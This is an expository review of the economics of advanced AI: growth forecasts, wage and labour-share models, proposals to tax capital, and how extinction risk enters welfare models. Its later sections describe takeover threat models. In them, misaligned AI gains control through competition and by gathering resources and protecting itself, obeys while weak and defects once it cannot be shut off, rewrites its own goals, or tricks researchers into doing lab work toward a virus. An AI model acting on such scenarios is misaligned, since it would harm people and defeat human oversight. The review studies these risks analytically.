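The survey can be used to test directly whether economists' growth forecasts differ because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about how that progress would affect the economy. If two economists both expect 2% growth under slow progress and 4% under rapid progress, but only one thinks rapid progress is likely, they disagree about AI. If they consider rapid progress equally likely, but one expects 3% growth in that case and the other expects 8%, they disagree about its economic effects.

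Karger and colleagues break down the total variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2025–29. About 84% comes from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario explains 16%, and disagreement about how likely each scenario is explains only 0.3%. For 2045–49, the first kind of disagreement explains 19% and the second still explains 0.3%.

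The calculation covers only economists, while Cunningham's claim is about the gap between economists and AI insiders, so it counts against him less than it seems to. Economists' forecasts differ little between scenarios, so disagreement about which scenario will happen can't explain much of the variation. Respondents may also have understood "rapid" differently, with one imagining AI slightly better than people and another a system that redesigns the world's factories in a year. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it was small, based on respondents' written explanations.

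An economist who became certain of rapid AI progress, but didn't change their views about economics, would raise their growth forecast for 2025–29 from 2.5% to 3.3% and expect 3.5% two decades later. An AI insider who expects 10 or 20% must therefore also disagree with this economist about economics, or be imagining AI far more advanced than in the rapid scenario. In a later survey, in February 2026, another expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents in the main survey did, but made about the same economic forecasts.

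Cunningham's explanation works well for estimates of what AI will do within ten years and poorly for forecasts of a world with very capable AI. Economists disagree mainly about how fast firms in that world would adopt AI and what would limit output.

### The July 2026 statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". Cunningham and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek organised it. Lichtenberg reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The four-sentence statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. The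 signatories call on economists, governments and technology leaders to study the effects and build institutions that steer AI towards benefiting society.

The statement gives no growth forecast or probability, proposes no specific policy, and doesn't mention human extinction. IBTimes UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years* points out that the statement also doesn't ask companies to slow AI development.

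The statement is only about what AI "may" and "could" do, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. Someone who gives such a transformation a 10% chance may well want governments to prepare for it. The survey results are therefore consistent with the statement, even though the median economist expects growth of 2.5%.

Acemoglu, for example, signed the statement. In its press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), he cites an "urgent need to redirect AI" to benefit workers and society. Lichtenberg writes that Acemoglu considers much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", but that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. These views are consistent, since AI can put many people out of work without making the economy much more productive.

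The organisers' statements are stronger than the text. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. The signatures show that many leading economists now take very fast change seriously, but they are not evidence of how likely it is.

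### Amodei's forecast and Goldin's reply

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that US growth will rise from about 2% to 10–15% a year. The Oxford economist Ian Goldin calls this an illusion in *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, October 2026). He argues that AI will do little for productivity in much of the economy, including childcare, elderly care, construction and hospitality. It could help in manufacturing and in professions such as law and banking, but these make up only about 20% of output in the US and Britain. If AI doubled productivity in these sectors, total output would rise by 20%.

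Goldin presents the gain from doubling productivity in a fifth of the economy as small, but if it happened within ten years it would add about 1.8 points a year to growth, more than even Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate. That figure may be too high, because it assumes that people value the extra output as much as what they already had. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the same doubling raises output by 11%, or about one point a year over a decade.

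Goldin's arithmetic is nevertheless a serious problem for Amodei's forecast. After ten years at 10% growth, an economy is 2.1 times as large as it would have been at 2%. If all the extra growth had to come from Goldin's 20%, output in those sectors would have to reach more than six times its trend level. People would have to want six times as much law, banking and manufacturing, while getting no more care or housing than they would have had at 2% growth.

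The best reply is that AI won't be limited to those sectors. Shops, transport companies, hospitals and schools also have office work, and robots could eventually do some construction and care work. AI could also more than double productivity wherever it can do the whole job. Goldin has in mind something like today's AI in a few industries, while Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" could work in every industry and speed up research. But Amodei's growth rates would require this AI both to have the abilities he forecasts and to overcome the obstacles Goldin describes, such as physical tasks and slow adoption.

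Goldin also thinks that AI could reduce growth. Data centres raise energy costs, which could keep inflation and interest rates high. Better treatment of chronic diseases would help people live longer, and more workers would then have to care for the elderly. A crash after the $2.4 trillion AI building boom could cause a recession. These effects are all plausible, but his case for a slowdown is much weaker than his case against 10% growth, because he doesn't estimate how large they would be, and the effects of energy costs and a crash would probably fade within a few years.

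### Growth so far

Measured growth doesn't yet show a large productivity gain from AI. In the baselines Karger and colleagues use for 2021 to 2025, US GDP grew by an average of 2.39% a year, labour productivity by 1.94% and TFP by 0.97%. That TFP growth is ordinary or slightly low compared with Jones and Tonetti's average of 1.2% for private business since 1950.

These averages respond slowly to changes in growth. By one estimate, the computer boom of the late 1990s added 0.65 points a year to TFP growth. If AI had begun to do the same in 2024, the five-year average to 2025 would be only 0.26 points higher, a difference that normal fluctuations could easily hide. Measured productivity could also be too low while firms reorganise around AI, as in the J-curve. The data are compatible with both Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, but they make it unlikely that AI was already adding several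 points a year by 2025.

AI can raise GDP even if it makes nobody more productive, because national accounts count a new data centre as output when a company builds it. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on an American data centre, including $600 million on imported chips. GDP is $400 million higher that year, even if the building then stands empty. (Statisticians subtract imports because other countries produced them.)

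The effect of this spending on growth depends on how much it increases from one year to the next. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, about $315 billion more than in 2025. That increase is about 1% of US GDP. If half of it went to imports, projects abroad or things other than AI, the rest would add around half a percentage point to growth in 2026. This boost from spending would be nearly as large as the one Aghion and Bunel expect from AI's effect on productivity.

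It would also end sooner. If the four companies spent $725 billion again in 2027, their investment would add nothing to that year's growth, because it would be no higher than in 2026. If they cut it to its 2025 level, the cut would subtract about as much from growth as the earlier increase had added.

Labour productivity can mislead in a similar way, because building more data centres raises a country's capital per worker even if its firms use AI badly. TFP is the better test because it subtracts the contribution of extra capital. It should rise if firms that use AI produce more with the same workers and equipment, which could happen years after companies pay for the data centres.

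## Who would receive the gains

A country's income goes partly to workers as pay, called the labour share, and partly to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. Faster growth makes most people richer only if they earn much of the added income as pay, own capital, or receive some of the income from capital through the government.

Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output a year, of which 60 go to workers. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, but the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. Total pay falls from 60 units to 50, while capital income rises from 40 units to 950. GDP per person has grown tenfold, but someone living on the average wage is 17% poorer. With a labour share of 5%, the economy would have to grow twelvefold to keep total pay at 60 units.

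The labour share in American private business has fallen by only seven percentage points since 1950. But a large fall would hurt most people, because few own much capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything.

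### How automation lowers and raises wages

Automation removes some work and makes the remaining human work more valuable. If robots learn to lay bricks, some bricklayers retrain as electricians, and the extra competition lowers electricians' pay. But houses also become cheaper, so people order more of them, and each new house needs wiring, which raises electricians' pay.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the balance between these two effects. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can.) It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines take over the least demanding tasks first and do them as well as people. While machines are plentiful, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and they earn more than a machine does. If machines learn new tasks faster than firms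 can build machines, people crowd into the remaining tasks. Eventually some of them return to work that machines can also do, and a worker then earns no more than a machine.

Wages depend as much on the number of machines as on what the machines can do. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61% of tasks automated. By their equations, raising that share to 80% cuts wages by 56% if firms add no machines, but increases wages by 19% if firms double their stock of machines.

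When some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth is the smaller of two numbers:

a / (1 − σ) and (G − a) / σ

Here *a* is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and G is the growth rate of the stock of machines once machines do nearly everything. Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5, and their other values imply a G of 18%.

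| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none, after a collapse |

Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. At 12%, wages grow quickly, but capital income grows faster still, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. (The paper says the labour share approaches one in this case, but its equations give zero.)

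The historical automation rate of 1.7% a year is far below 9%, which suggests that faster automation would raise wages for a long time. But this depends on firms being able to add machines at 18% a year. If they could add them at only 5% a year, wage growth would peak at an automation rate of 2.5%, and wages would collapse if the automation rate rose above 5%.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios. They took the dates for full automation from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years.

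| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Full automation within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Keeps growing | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

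In the two scenarios with full automation, wages fall to about 36% of their starting level and stay there while the economy keeps growing. In the last scenario, wages recover because firms eventually build enough machines to make people scarce again. Something like this could happen if AI automated office work within a few years but took much longer to automate physical work. Workers would then need help for about a decade, rather than permanently, as they would after full automation.

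Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. If these account for 10% of income and their supply can't grow, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slowest scenario, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. Automating research improves the outlook, because in the model new ideas make both people and machines more productive. People could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge or priest, and enough such jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. When Korinek and Suh let workers' skills differ, a shrinking group earns rising wages while most people's work loses much of its value.

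### If machines can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long run of an economy where computers can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives energy, food and science as likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is "supplementary". Computers eventually take over all bottleneck work, since leaving any of it to a limited number of people would hold back growth, but people may keep some supplementary work.

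Once computing can replace workers, their pay cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to do their jobs. If the computing that could do a nurse's job would otherwise produce $40,000 of output a year, no hospital would pay a nurse more than $40,000. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this limit, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing while pay does not, so the labour share falls towards zero.

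The labour share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all computers together can perform about 10^21. Even at the lower figure, the world's eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of all existing computers. On that figure, his formula implies that computing power would have to grow about 1.5 million-fold for the labour share to fall to 5%. At the pace of 1980 to 2007, when computing power grew a thousandfold, that would take about 55 years. It could happen much sooner, because computing power for AI is growing faster than that and an AI might need less of it than a brain does.

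Restrepo also finds that total pay never falls below its level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so an efficient economy has to pay them at least that much. Restrepo assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

Machines can cause the same problem, which is why wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Workers in the model start out using machines, and full automation roughly triples the cost of renting one. A zone without AI could no longer afford the machines its workers used before.

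Restrepo's guarantee also covers only total pay, so people in particular occupations could still lose badly. Pay in each occupation changes gradually if a shortage of computing sets the pace of automation, but if computing is plentiful and the pace depends on learning how to automate each task, pay can drop suddenly once machines can do an occupation's last remaining task.

Workers can do much better in Jones and Tonetti's model. If people always keep 3% of tasks and machines do the other 97%, capital's share of income falls to zero and workers eventually receive everything. If machines take over every task by some date, capital's share rises to 100%. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, capital's share hardly changes. Restrepo rules out the outcome in which workers receive everything by assuming that computers can do any work at some finite cost.

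### Taxing and sharing the income from capital

In the economy that grew tenfold, a 10% tax on capital income would raise 95 units, or 0.95 for each of the 100 people. Average pay has fallen from 0.6 units per person to 0.5, so someone with average pay and no capital would have 1.45 units, 2.4 times as much as before. Even someone who had lost all their pay would have more than the old average pay. A tax of just over 1% would replace the pay that workers as a group had lost.

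These figures are somewhat high because part of capital income goes toward replacing worn-out machines. If a third went toward replacement and the government taxed only the rest, a 10% tax would give each person 0.63 units, still slightly more than average pay before AI.

If growth is fast enough, even a modest tax would prevent widespread poverty. The harder questions are what to tax and whether owners could avoid the tax. Growiec and colleagues survey the main proposals.

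| Proposal | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income from a capital tax | Everyone receives the same cash payment | Owners can move capital abroad or hide income |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives a share of capital that they can't sell | Companies may leave if they have to hand over shares |
| Token tax | Governments charge for the use of AI models | AI software may earn a shrinking part of income |
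| Permits for chips and robots | Governments auction permits and share out the money | Countries have to agree on limits and enforce them |
| Land or energy tax | Governments tax inputs that AI needs | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income |
| Consumption tax | Governments tax spending and leave investment alone | It usually takes a larger part of poor people's income |

A token is a small piece of text that an AI model processes. Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on tokens to become the least effective way to tax AI, even though it seems the most direct. Companies can copy software almost for free, but every copy needs chips to run on and often a robot to control. If chips and robots stay scarce, most income will eventually go to their owners.

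Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. Universal basic capital would give people shares, whose value grows automatically with the economy. With a tax, owners would keep their capital and have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly. Korinek and Lockwood, whose 2026 paper the survey covers, add that shares in AI companies work as insurance, because they would be worth most if AI replaced a lot of labour and little if AI disappointed and people kept their jobs. The survey ranks policies by their effect on inequality but leaves out how people and firms would respond, so it can't be used to work out how large a tax or share fund should be.

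The strongest economic objection to capital taxes is that they discourage investment. According to Korinek and Suh's saving equation, a 10% tax on capital income after depreciation would cut growth in their fully automated economy from 18% a year to 16%. After ten years the economy would be about five times its original size instead of six. People without capital would still be much better off with the tax, because without it their income wouldn't grow at all. The tax would hurt workers more before full automation, when their wages depend on firms building machines quickly enough. This supports Korinek and Lockwood's proposal to rely mainly on consumption taxes during the transition and to tax capital directly once much of the economy's output goes to AI instead of human consumption.

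Critics of a basic income also worry that people would work less. Experiments have generally found only small effects on work, although no country has permanently adopted a basic income. The worry matters less as automation advances, because the economy depends less on human labor.

Capital flight is harder to deal with, because each country can gain by taxing capital less than its neighbours do. One proposal in the survey would base a company's contribution on its sales in a country, so moving its headquarters or data centres would not reduce what it owes there.

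### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists can't yet test predictions about a fully automated economy, but they can check payroll records for signs that AI is already eliminating jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They find no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms in the data has grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

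Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss many more, and base pay changed little.

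Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rose where they use it mainly to support their own work. This pattern is consistent with automation both removing work and making the remaining work more valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace textbook knowledge, which new graduates have, than knowledge from experience.

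They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, though AI might affect exactly the jobs that depend on formal education. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new results, reports that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

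Other checks make AI a more likely cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer jobs. Young workers in exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

Studies using other data have produced mixed results. SIEPR reports that other researchers have found less hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of generative AI, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that workers adopted chatbots quickly but that their earnings and hours hardly changed. It also cites a study that found job losses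 in American regions where firms adopted AI, and another that linked exposure to employment growth in Europe before generative AI. Young people seem to be finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

### Countries that import AI

Most countries have no leading AI company, so much of the income from AI could go to owners abroad. If foreigners owned 80% of the capital in the economy that grew tenfold, its own people would receive only 240 of the 1,000 units it produced. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership could make incomes within the country more equal, since it would have fewer rich owners, but the country as a whole would be poorer.

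Ruan's review also cites evidence that rich and poor countries differ sharply in how exposed their jobs are to AI and how digitally ready they are to use it. Poor countries would gain the most from extra income, so their people may accept more risk to get it. But a tax on AI companies in the United States would not help them unless Americans chose to share the revenue. Contributions based on local sales would at least let a country collect money from foreign AI companies with no offices or data centres there.

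## How human extinction enters economic models

The growth forecasts described so far assume that people survive to receive the income. Economists who drop this assumption multiply the benefit people get from consumption in each future year by the probability that humanity is still alive then:

welfare = sum over all years of (discount factor × probability of survival × benefit from consumption)

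The discount factor makes distant years count for less, and after extinction the benefit is zero forever. To use the formula, an economist has to decide when extinction could happen and how likely it is.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Economists consider the two dangers that Jones describes in his slides, people misusing AI and AI pursuing its own goals. Growiec and Prettner (2026) model only the second in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses AI researchers' term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The AI in their model doesn't have to be hostile or conscious, only to have different goals from people and need the same energy and materials. They expect such a system to gain control partly through competition, because firms and armies that wait for slow human decisions would lose to those that don't. They also argue that protecting itself and gathering resources would help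 a system reach almost any goal. Since they leave out misuse and accidents, they think the total risk is higher than the risk they study.

### A one-time risk and a yearly risk

Some models include a one-time risk of extinction, and others include a risk that recurs every year. A yearly risk of 1% gives a 33% chance of extinction over 40 years, not 40%, because extinction can happen only once.

The table compares a one-time risk of 10% with two yearly risks that add up to about the same amount in the first decade.

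| Total risk after | One-time risk of 10% | 1% every year | 1% a year, halving every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40 years | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 100 years | 10% | 63% | 18% |
| 500 years | 10% | 99% | 18% |

Over the long run, it matters more whether the yearly risk of extinction shrinks than whether it starts at 1% or 2%. If the risk never shrinks, extinction eventually becomes almost certain.

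Modelling extinction as a one-time risk makes sense if an AI would seize control as soon as it could. Misuse is better modelled as a yearly risk, because each year gives more people a chance to try. The choice also affects a model's conclusions, since people who have survived a one-time risk have no reason to stop using AI, while people facing a yearly risk might use it until they are rich and then switch it off. Jones has modelled both kinds of risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) uses a one-time risk of 1%, which arrives after about ten years.

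### Where the probabilities come from

The best-known estimates of extinction risk from AI come from surveys of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The newest survey that asks about extinction dates from December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of them said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

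The median may not have risen since the previous survey, in 2023. That survey asked the question in three ways, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives a median of 5% or 10% for each. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in an even newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this is a view about policy rather than a probability.

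Professional forecasters give lower numbers. Growiec and Prettner cite 0.38% for "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that humanity dies out or nearly does by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Metaculus users may be too optimistic, because they couldn't collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

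Individual experts disagree even more. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it above 95%. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

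Critics think such numbers have no reliable basis. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction. If others declined for the same reason, the results are too high. The effect could be large in the newest survey, because only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. But researchers who worry about AI may also have been too busy to answer, so nobody knows the size or direction of the bias.

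Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a more basic objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way weather forecasters check theirs, by seeing whether it rained on 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. Hanania adds that outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but experts disagree about this risk.

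The usual reply to people who refuse to put a number on extinction risk is that any decision implies one. Suppose a government would accept a risk of up to 2% for the benefits of a new AI system. If it allows the system, it is acting as if the risk is at most 2%, and if it bans the system, as if the risk is higher.

This is right, and although it doesn't make the survey answers more accurate, it means that a rough range can be enough. A government that accepts at most a 2% risk should make the same choice whether the risk is 5% or 50%. But the researchers' middle range of 1 to 25% includes that limit, so that range doesn't settle the choice. One of Hanania's readers also points out that optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict AI, in which case those estimates would be no argument against restricting it.

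### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner make no prediction of their own. They split p(doom) into four probabilities, each of which assumes that the AI has reached that stage:

1. Transformative AI arrives (p₁).
2. It takes over the important decisions, and people can no longer overrule it (p₂).
3. It is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃).
4. Its goals are good at first, but it fails to correct them as circumstances change (p₄).

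Doom can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is 50%, p(doom) is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

The same p(doom) can stand for very different futures. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they choose values to illustrate various viewpoints. Three of their examples lead to these outcomes:

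| Viewpoint | Doom | Growth explosion, people survive | AI under human control | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is a coin toss | 19% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| AI arrives, but people probably keep control | 19.5% | 10.5% | 70% | 0% |
| AI probably takes over, but is probably friendly | 15% | 65% | 20% | 0% |

Two people who roughly agree about extinction could therefore disagree tenfold about the chance of enormous wealth.

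Growiec and Prettner also describe five ways in which a takeover could go wrong:

- The AI values something people don't need, such as paperclips, and uses all energy and materials to make it.
- Its idea of human welfare leaves out something vital, such as fresh water, so it stops providing it.
- Its idea of human welfare includes something deadly, such as a new drug that makes people blissful and kills them.
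- It ignores side effects of growth, such as pollution, until they become lethal.
- It stops working after people have become unable to run the economy without it.

Growiec and Prettner don't treat surviving an AI takeover as proof of safety because, although a paperclip-maximizing AI would kill everyone at once, pollution might take decades to do so.

### How much risk their planner accepts

Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept. Without a takeover, consumption grows safely by 1.75% a year. With a takeover, it grows much faster, but people may die. The answer depends mainly on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the total benefit from growth has an upper limit.

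The table shows their results for growth of 30% a year after a takeover and a discount rate of 3%.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They consider 1.5 realistic, so their main result is 0.28% (misprinted once in the paper as 0.0028%). The last column describes an AI that is certain to kill everyone eventually. The planner accepts it if extinction is 196 years away because, at a 3% discount rate, a year that distant counts about 0.3% as much as this year.

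If the yearly risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never accepts the AI when γ is 1.5. If the risk levels off, the planner accepts the AI only if the risk stays below about 0.009% a year.

These very low limits come largely from the value the model assigns to life today. Consumption is measured in multiples of a minimum at which being alive is no better than being dead. Setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times this minimum reproduces the published results, which suggests that Growiec and Prettner entered consumption in dollars, making the minimum one dollar a year. At a γ of 1.5, people at this level of consumption already have 99.5% of the highest possible benefit. Growth can add only the remaining 0.5%, so the planner would reject a 1% extinction risk even for infinite wealth.

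In this calculation, a year of life is worth as much as about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses the $10 million that American policymakers typically assign to a life, which is about 180 years of consumption for someone with 40 years left to live. That makes each year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption. If Growiec and Prettner's equations used this value, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of about 20% at a γ of 1.5, and 10% at a γ of 2. A ceiling on the benefit of consumption is therefore not enough to justify their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe. (The next section covers Jones's own calculations of acceptable risk.)

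The 0.28% limit also can't be compared directly with most published estimates of p(doom), because it assumes that AI has taken over, while they include the chance that it never does. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of the superforecasters' view, the overall estimate of 0.38% combines a 2% chance that AI takes over with a 19% risk of doom if it does, and the 19% is the figure to compare with the limit. Forecasters can therefore give a low p(doom) because they think AI will probably stay weak, even if they would be very worried about a powerful one.

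### Whether explosive growth and extinction go together

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down. This assumption, which is plausible but not necessary, ties enormous wealth to extinction risk. Shareholders own companies without approving each purchase, and people might likewise set an AI's goals and leave the daily decisions to it. They would still have to notice if it began to pursue other goals, which could be hard if it worked much faster than they did.

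The best evidence on the connection between AI progress and catastrophe comes from a survey in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how likely experts think it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. The median estimate is 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains an assistant, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one of this size could happen.

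If both scenarios are equally likely, five out of six AI catastrophes would happen in the world with rapid progress, but that world would still have a 90% chance of avoiding one. This supports Jones's view that the same AI could bring both great benefits and great danger. However, the survey links danger to what AI can do, not directly to economic growth. In Karger and colleagues' survey, even rapid AI progress did not lead economists to expect explosive growth. A catastrophe of this size would leave most people alive, so the risk of extinction is presumably lower.

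Growth and danger can be combined in four ways, and each combination has supporters.

| | Low extinction risk | High extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | Effective accelerationists | Amodei |
| **Slow growth** | Acemoglu, Nordhaus | Yudkowsky |

**Fast growth and low risk.** O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, describe effective accelerationism as a Silicon Valley movement that wants rapid, unrestricted technological development and believes everything good comes from growth. The best economic argument for expecting fast growth with low risk is that firms buy AI only if it does what they want, so an AI that transforms the economy would have to be controllable. The best reply is that a system might obey while it is weak and stop obeying once people can no longer switch it off. O'Neill and colleagues disagree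 with the accelerationists because they think competition for profit and speed discourages safety, and that an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth at people's expense.

Amodei predicts growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Growiec and Prettner cite his p(doom) as 10 to 25%. Jones takes this combination of fast growth and high risk seriously without predicting it. One of Hanania's readers thinks the two are so closely linked that the most likely outcomes are extinction or not much change. The reader argues that an AI able to cure all diseases would probably also be able to kill everyone. This is a good reason to expect great danger from very capable AI, but it doesn't show that such an AI would be likely to kill everyone.

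Growiec and Prettner use Acemoglu and Nordhaus as examples of a view they call "more of the same", in which transformative AI doesn't arrive. They assume that AI then poses no extinction risk. This follows for an AI takeover but not for misuse, because an AI could help someone design a virus without being able to run a company.

**Slow growth and high risk.** Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth and then sudden human extinction. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that AI will not stop at human ability, and that a system able to rewrite itself would not keep the goals its developers gave it. If AI passed human ability inside one company within months, factories and hospitals would have no time to adopt the technology. In the models of AI research described earlier, software can improve itself rapidly while the rest of the economy barely speeds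 up. But those models do not cover whether such a system would try to kill people or could succeed.

Jones's argument about weak links also makes slow growth and high risk more plausible, because essential tasks limit how much a very capable AI can add to the economy but not how much it can destroy. In Jones and Tonetti's equation, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, making software infinitely productive raises output by only 0.9%. If an attack instead destroyed 90% of what software does, output would fall by about half.

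But weak links also hinder an attacker, and killing everyone takes many steps. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus fails if the sequence, the temperature or the order of steps is wrong. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that researchers already ask AI which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system could trick them into doing the lab work. Jones's argument is therefore much stronger for a financial collapse, which might take only one successful attack, than for extinction.

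Slow growth over the next decade would reassure people who expect a boom to come before any extinction, because it would suggest that the most dangerous systems are still far away. People who agree with Yudkowsky would not be reassured, because he expects growth to look normal until the end.

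## How much extinction risk faster growth would be worth

If an AI brought very fast growth but also some chance of killing everyone, a society would have to decide whether to use it and for how long. Charles Jones studied this choice with two small models in his 2023 paper, published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). The first model has a yearly risk of extinction and the second a one-time risk.

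### When to stop using a dangerous AI

In the first model, people use the AI for T years. Each year of use makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a probability δ that everyone dies. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. People should choose the T that gives the highest expected welfare, which is proportional to:

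e^(−δT) × u(c)

Here e^(−δT) is the probability of surviving T years of use, c is consumption after those years, and u(c) is the yearly benefit, or utility, that a person gets from it. The rule for stopping takes three steps:

1. Another year of use brings a probability δ of losing u(c), so it costs δ × u(c).
2. It also raises consumption by g × c. Each extra dollar adds u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c).
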